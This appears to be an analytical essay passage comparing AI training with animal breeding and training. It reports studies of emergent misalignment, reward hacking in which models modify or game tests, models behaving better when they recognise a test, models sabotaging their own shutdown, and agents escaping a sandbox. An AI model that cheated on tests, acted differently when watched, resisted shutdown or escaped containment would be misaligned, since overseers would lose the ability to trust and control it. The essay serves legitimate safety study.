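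A single meek breed is enough to support this reply, because it shows that Hendrycks's conditions don't guarantee selfishness. Boudry and Friederich also claim that AI development is more like domestication than blind evolution, which requires a closer match between AI development and domestication. They base this claim on human control over reproduction. People decided what to build and release, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since an army could select AI systems for lethality, much as some breeders select dogs for aggression.

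Market pressure might still produce results that no developer wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition made air travel safer because passengers and regulators demanded safety. But broiler chickens and flat-faced dogs also come from competitive markets, where buyers' preferences harmed the animals. Competition tends to give buyers more of what they choose, whether or not it is safe. These examples support the narrow conclusion that markets need not breed selfishness, but not the hope that markets will make AI safe.

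An AI system that understood how people were selecting it could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that it would have no reason to pretend unless it was already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but selfishness could have another source. A system with almost any goal may want to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Boudry and Friederich set this possibility aside and don't claim to have ruled out other disasters.

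In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) admits that domestication has changed animals only superficially in some respects. After thousands of years of breeding, cattle and pigs still struggle for their lives at slaughter. He thinks AI developers should aim for something closer to the cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants to be eaten. The AI equivalent would be a system that never resists being switched off or reprogrammed. Livestock don't show that this is possible, because breeders have never produced such an animal, but breeders have seldom had much reason to try.

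Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems go feral by copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. Blind selection could then make them selfish over many generations. The warning requires only that the copies vary, inherit their differences and compete without anyone choosing among them, so it doesn't depend on a close match with feral pigs or chickens.

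Highly capable systems might instead design their own successors, which Boudry and Friederich would not count as blind selection. But people would no longer be choosing, so what breeders have achieved would be weak evidence about the result.

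## AI training compared with breeding and animal training

Whether dogs or chimpanzees are a useful guide to AI depends on how closely AI training resembles what people have done to animals. Most of the recent evidence concerns language models, neural networks that produce text. Developers start with a network whose internal numbers are random and a huge collection of text. For each position in the text, the network gives every possible next word a probability, and gradient descent adjusts the numbers to reduce the error −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that really came next. This stage is called pre-training. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers continue the same procedure on a much smaller set of example questions with good answers, as Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes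 its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A coding model, for instance, usually earns its reward when its program passes a set of tests, according to Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*

Reinforcement learning resembles operant conditioning because rewards make a behaviour more frequent. But it is more like breeding in that it changes the network itself, and every later copy has those changes.

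| | Breeding | Animal training | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Gene frequencies in a population | What one animal has learned | The internal numbers of one network |
| Precision | Low, because each offspring gets a random half of each parent's variants | Moderate, because the trainer chooses what to reward | High for the measured error, much lower for behaviour outside training |
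| Speed | About ten generations for friendly foxes | Minutes to months | Hours for a small adjustment, months for a large new model |
| What people can inspect | Behaviour, bodies and DNA | Mostly behaviour | Every internal number, though few have a known meaning |
| Copying the result | Only roughly, since offspring vary | Impossible, since each animal starts again | Exact and cheap |
| Who is more capable | People, apart from strength, speed and some senses | People, with the same exceptions | Depends on the task |

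### Bad advice in one field, bad behaviour in others

Breeding for one trait often changes others, as happened when people bred chickens for growth and cows for milk. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also have wide side effects. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

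In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then got the same result by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect, even though a reward is only a score, with no malicious text for the model to copy.

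Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a well-controlled version with four models and three subjects: medicine, law and security. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers and another on good answers in the same subject. They asked each copy eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model judge the replies. The copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies 16.7% to 35% of the time, compared with 0 to 0.42% (one reply in 240) for the others.

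As in pleiotropy, a single cause seems to affect several behaviours. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains and sarcastic ones. Training it on bad medical advice strengthens a character likely to give such advice, along with that character's other habits. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity they called a "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to a normal model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppressed the misalignment. This is more direct evidence of a shared cause than anyone has for tameness and white patches in foxes.

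Models vary greatly in how far the effect spreads. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. They measured the change as

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A model that misbehaved in 20% of answers before training and 60% afterwards would score 0.5. The averages ran from 0.565 for one model to 0.001 for another. The highest score may partly reflect lost ability, because that model also did worse on ordinary tests. The lowest may reflect the method of fine-tuning, which left much of that model's unusual network untouched. Each combination also had only one training run, so luck may explain some of the differences.

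The measurements are not very stable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and how they treated borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Some of the effect may therefore come from unusual training of any kind. This is unlikely to explain all of Vetter and colleagues' result, since that study's controls used the same subjects and its misalignment rates were much higher.

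Developers may be able to reverse the change far faster than breeders could restore fertility in dairy cows. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in one model with little more than a hundred examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a similar recovery after about 40 examples, but the good answers in their training data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They studied mainly one model and one subject, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that a model can appear to recover because of a superficial feature of the training data.

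AI training therefore broadly resembles breeding, in that selecting or training for one behaviour can change others that share a cause. However, breeders can estimate a genetic correlation and use it to predict the side effect in the next generation, while nobody has a comparable formula for predicting the side effects of training a new model.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

The dolphin Spock reportedly tore up a paper bag to earn a fish for each piece. AI researchers call the equivalent behaviour reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

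A clever solution is often hard to tell from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using programming tasks that can't be passed honestly. It alters the tests in existing tasks so that they contradict the written instructions, and it tells models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests. Any model that passes must therefore have broken the rules. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in a set drawn from large software projects, but only 2.9% in a set of simpler, self-contained problems.

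Other tests have also found large differences between models and tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found rates of reward hacking from 20.8% to 76.1% across seven AI agents, models that can use tools and carry out several steps by themselves. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from 0 to 13.9%. These figures come from different tasks, so they can't show whether the problem is growing. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that reward hacking declined over time among Anthropic's models, but cannot rule out that the cheating merely moved to harder tasks.

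Difficulty does seem to affect whether models take shortcuts. Gui found that nearly every model he tested tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. He calls this a "learned shortcut" and says models picked it up because some training tasks had leaked their answers. For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that honest work passes 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, while a shortcut passes half of both. Training would then favour honest work on easy tasks and the shortcut on hard ones. But Gui did not observe the models' training, and the same pattern would appear if models looked for a shortcut only after getting stuck.

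This is the closest of the four parallels because in both cases trainers reward something they can count, and the reward strengthens whatever produces it. The main difference is that nobody could tell Spock the aim was a clean pool, whereas the models in *ImpossibleBench* had a written statement of what people wanted. Many of them still followed the tests instead.

### Sliding back towards earlier training

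The Brelands' pigs learned to carry coins and later went back to rooting. Ji and colleagues argue that language models have a similar tendency, which they call elasticity, to return to what they learned first.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safe training were the safest at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. Safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model returning close to its pre-trained state. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

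In another experiment, they saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained each one on answers from an earlier or a later snapshot. Training on answers from an earlier snapshot left a smaller training error than training on answers from a later one in all 27 comparisons, although one difference was only 0.0002.

Their explanation rests on the amount of data. Pre-training uses far more text than alignment, and they derive a rule similar to the one for two springs joined end to end:

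size of pre-training data × change in fit to it ≈ size of alignment data × change in fit to it.

If the pre-training data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a small amount of further training would disturb the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pre-training data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this idea and argues that reversion comes mainly from new examples that conflict strongly with the aligned model's answers. If so, developers could reduce reversion by choosing later training data carefully.

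The rule depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the experiments used small models from 2023 and 2024. The fall in safety also has a simpler explanation, since a model trained on unsafe answers will become less safe whether or not pre-training pulls it back. The levelling-off and the snapshot comparisons are better evidence for elasticity than the fall.

Reversion may also contribute to emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, suggest that narrow training may partly erase a model's safety training and leave behaviour like that of an earlier stage. They compared scores for the same questions before any safety training and after the narrow training. The correlation averaged about 0.3 in the larger question sets, so the earlier scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the later ones.

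The models' reversion resembles instinctive drift mostly in name. The pigs drifted even though their trainers still rewarded them for carrying coins and never rewarded rooting, whereas the models changed because researchers trained them further, sometimes towards the opposite behaviour. A model whose internal numbers stay fixed cannot drift in this way. The pigs rooted because of an inherited feeding system, but Ji and colleagues attribute the models' reversion to the volume of training text. An AI equivalent would be a model that returned to its old behaviour while developers were still rewarding the new behaviour.

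### Models that recognise a test

The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic because he responded to his questioner's movements. Similarly, a language model can seem well behaved because it responds to signs that it is being tested.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as hiding a relevant fact from the user or secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The team found causal evidence that this recognition made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may be specific to tests.

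Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in every test it recognises. Testers will see it misbehave in only 2% of tests. Running more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Gui reports that some models realised they were in a benchmark and still tried to find the answers. They may have learned that a high score matters most in a benchmark, whereas the models in the other experiment had learned that testers look for dishonesty.

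Hans is an imperfect comparison because his questioners leaked the right answer, which Pfungst could prevent by using questioners who didn't know it. Hiding the answer from the examiner does not help if a model can tell from the task that it is being tested. Testers have to make their tasks resemble real work, and a more capable model may notice smaller differences. Models can also adapt to being tested, especially if developers keep training them on the results of similar tests. The dogs that took forbidden food when a person left the room are a closer parallel, since they behaved differently depending on whether anyone was watching.

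Words such as "recognise" and "deceive" can also suggest more than an experiment has found. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which they think relied too much on anecdotes and attributed too many human traits to apes. Gupta and colleagues give the example of models that sabotaged their own shutdown, which some people took as a sign of self-preservation. A follow-up traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. A model that hides information is a problem whatever its inner state, but the right remedy depends on the cause.

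### Exact copies, internal inspection and plain instructions

AI developers have three advantages over breeders and trainers. The first is that they can copy a model exactly. Vetter and colleagues could give identical copies different training, which ruled out the possibility that one had started out worse, whereas the Novosibirsk team had to start its lines from foxes that already differed.

Copying a model also makes rare faults easier to find. If a model fails once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 independent tests have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Testers can run thousands of copies at once, whereas the tiger Montecore took years to give about 2,000 performances. The tests work only if they resemble real use. Copying also spreads faults, because every copy has the same flaws, whereas one dog being dangerous is little evidence that another is.

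The second advantage is that researchers can examine a model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues mixed small amounts of bad data into otherwise good training sets. With 5% bad data, activity in the toxic persona pattern had already risen substantially, although the model still showed no misalignment on the usual test of behaviour. Breeders have no such early warning, because the gene regions they know of explain so little of an animal's behaviour.

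However, inspection is far from complete. Wang and colleagues knew which bad behaviour they were looking for, and finding an unknown one would be harder. Gupta and colleagues also warn that deception detectors can react to surface features such as role-play or a villainous character, even when the model is being honest.

The third advantage is that developers can tell a model what they want. Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the simpler tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the tasks under the loosest instructions. When the instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1%, a larger change than any trainer could have made in a dolphin's behaviour with a sentence.

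Instructions worked less well on harder tasks. In the large software projects, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, though letting it hand the problem to a person reduced the rate to 9%. In *BAITBENCH*, an instruction lowered the average rate by about six percentage points. Understanding instructions helps, but a model can evidently understand what people mean without always acting on it.

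### Capability, speed and fences

Animals have always been less capable than their keepers in the ways that matter most for control. A bull is stronger than a farmer, but it can't read the farmer's breeding plan, repair its own gate or do work the farmer can't check. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

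That makes AI training harder to supervise. A dairy farmer can weigh the milk, but someone who rewards a long piece of software may not know whether it works as intended. Zhong and colleagues used other models as monitors, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on simple programming problems but only 42% to 65% on large projects. Wang and colleagues point out that if cheating becomes undetectable, training will reward it, and the habit could then spread to other behaviour, as bad advice did.

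Breeding also changed animals slowly, so keepers could study each litter before choosing the next parents. A developer can change a model's behaviour across many subjects in one short round of fine-tuning. This speed helps developers fix problems, but it leaves them less time to notice a side effect before people start using the model.

Finally, people could rely on fences. SeaWorld's barriers protected trainers regardless of why a whale attacked. Developers keep AI agents in restricted computer environments for the same reason, and in Gui's tests these barriers held. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A fence that holds a bull will probably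 hold its calves, but a more capable AI model is better at finding weaknesses in software and may get past barriers that held its predecessor.
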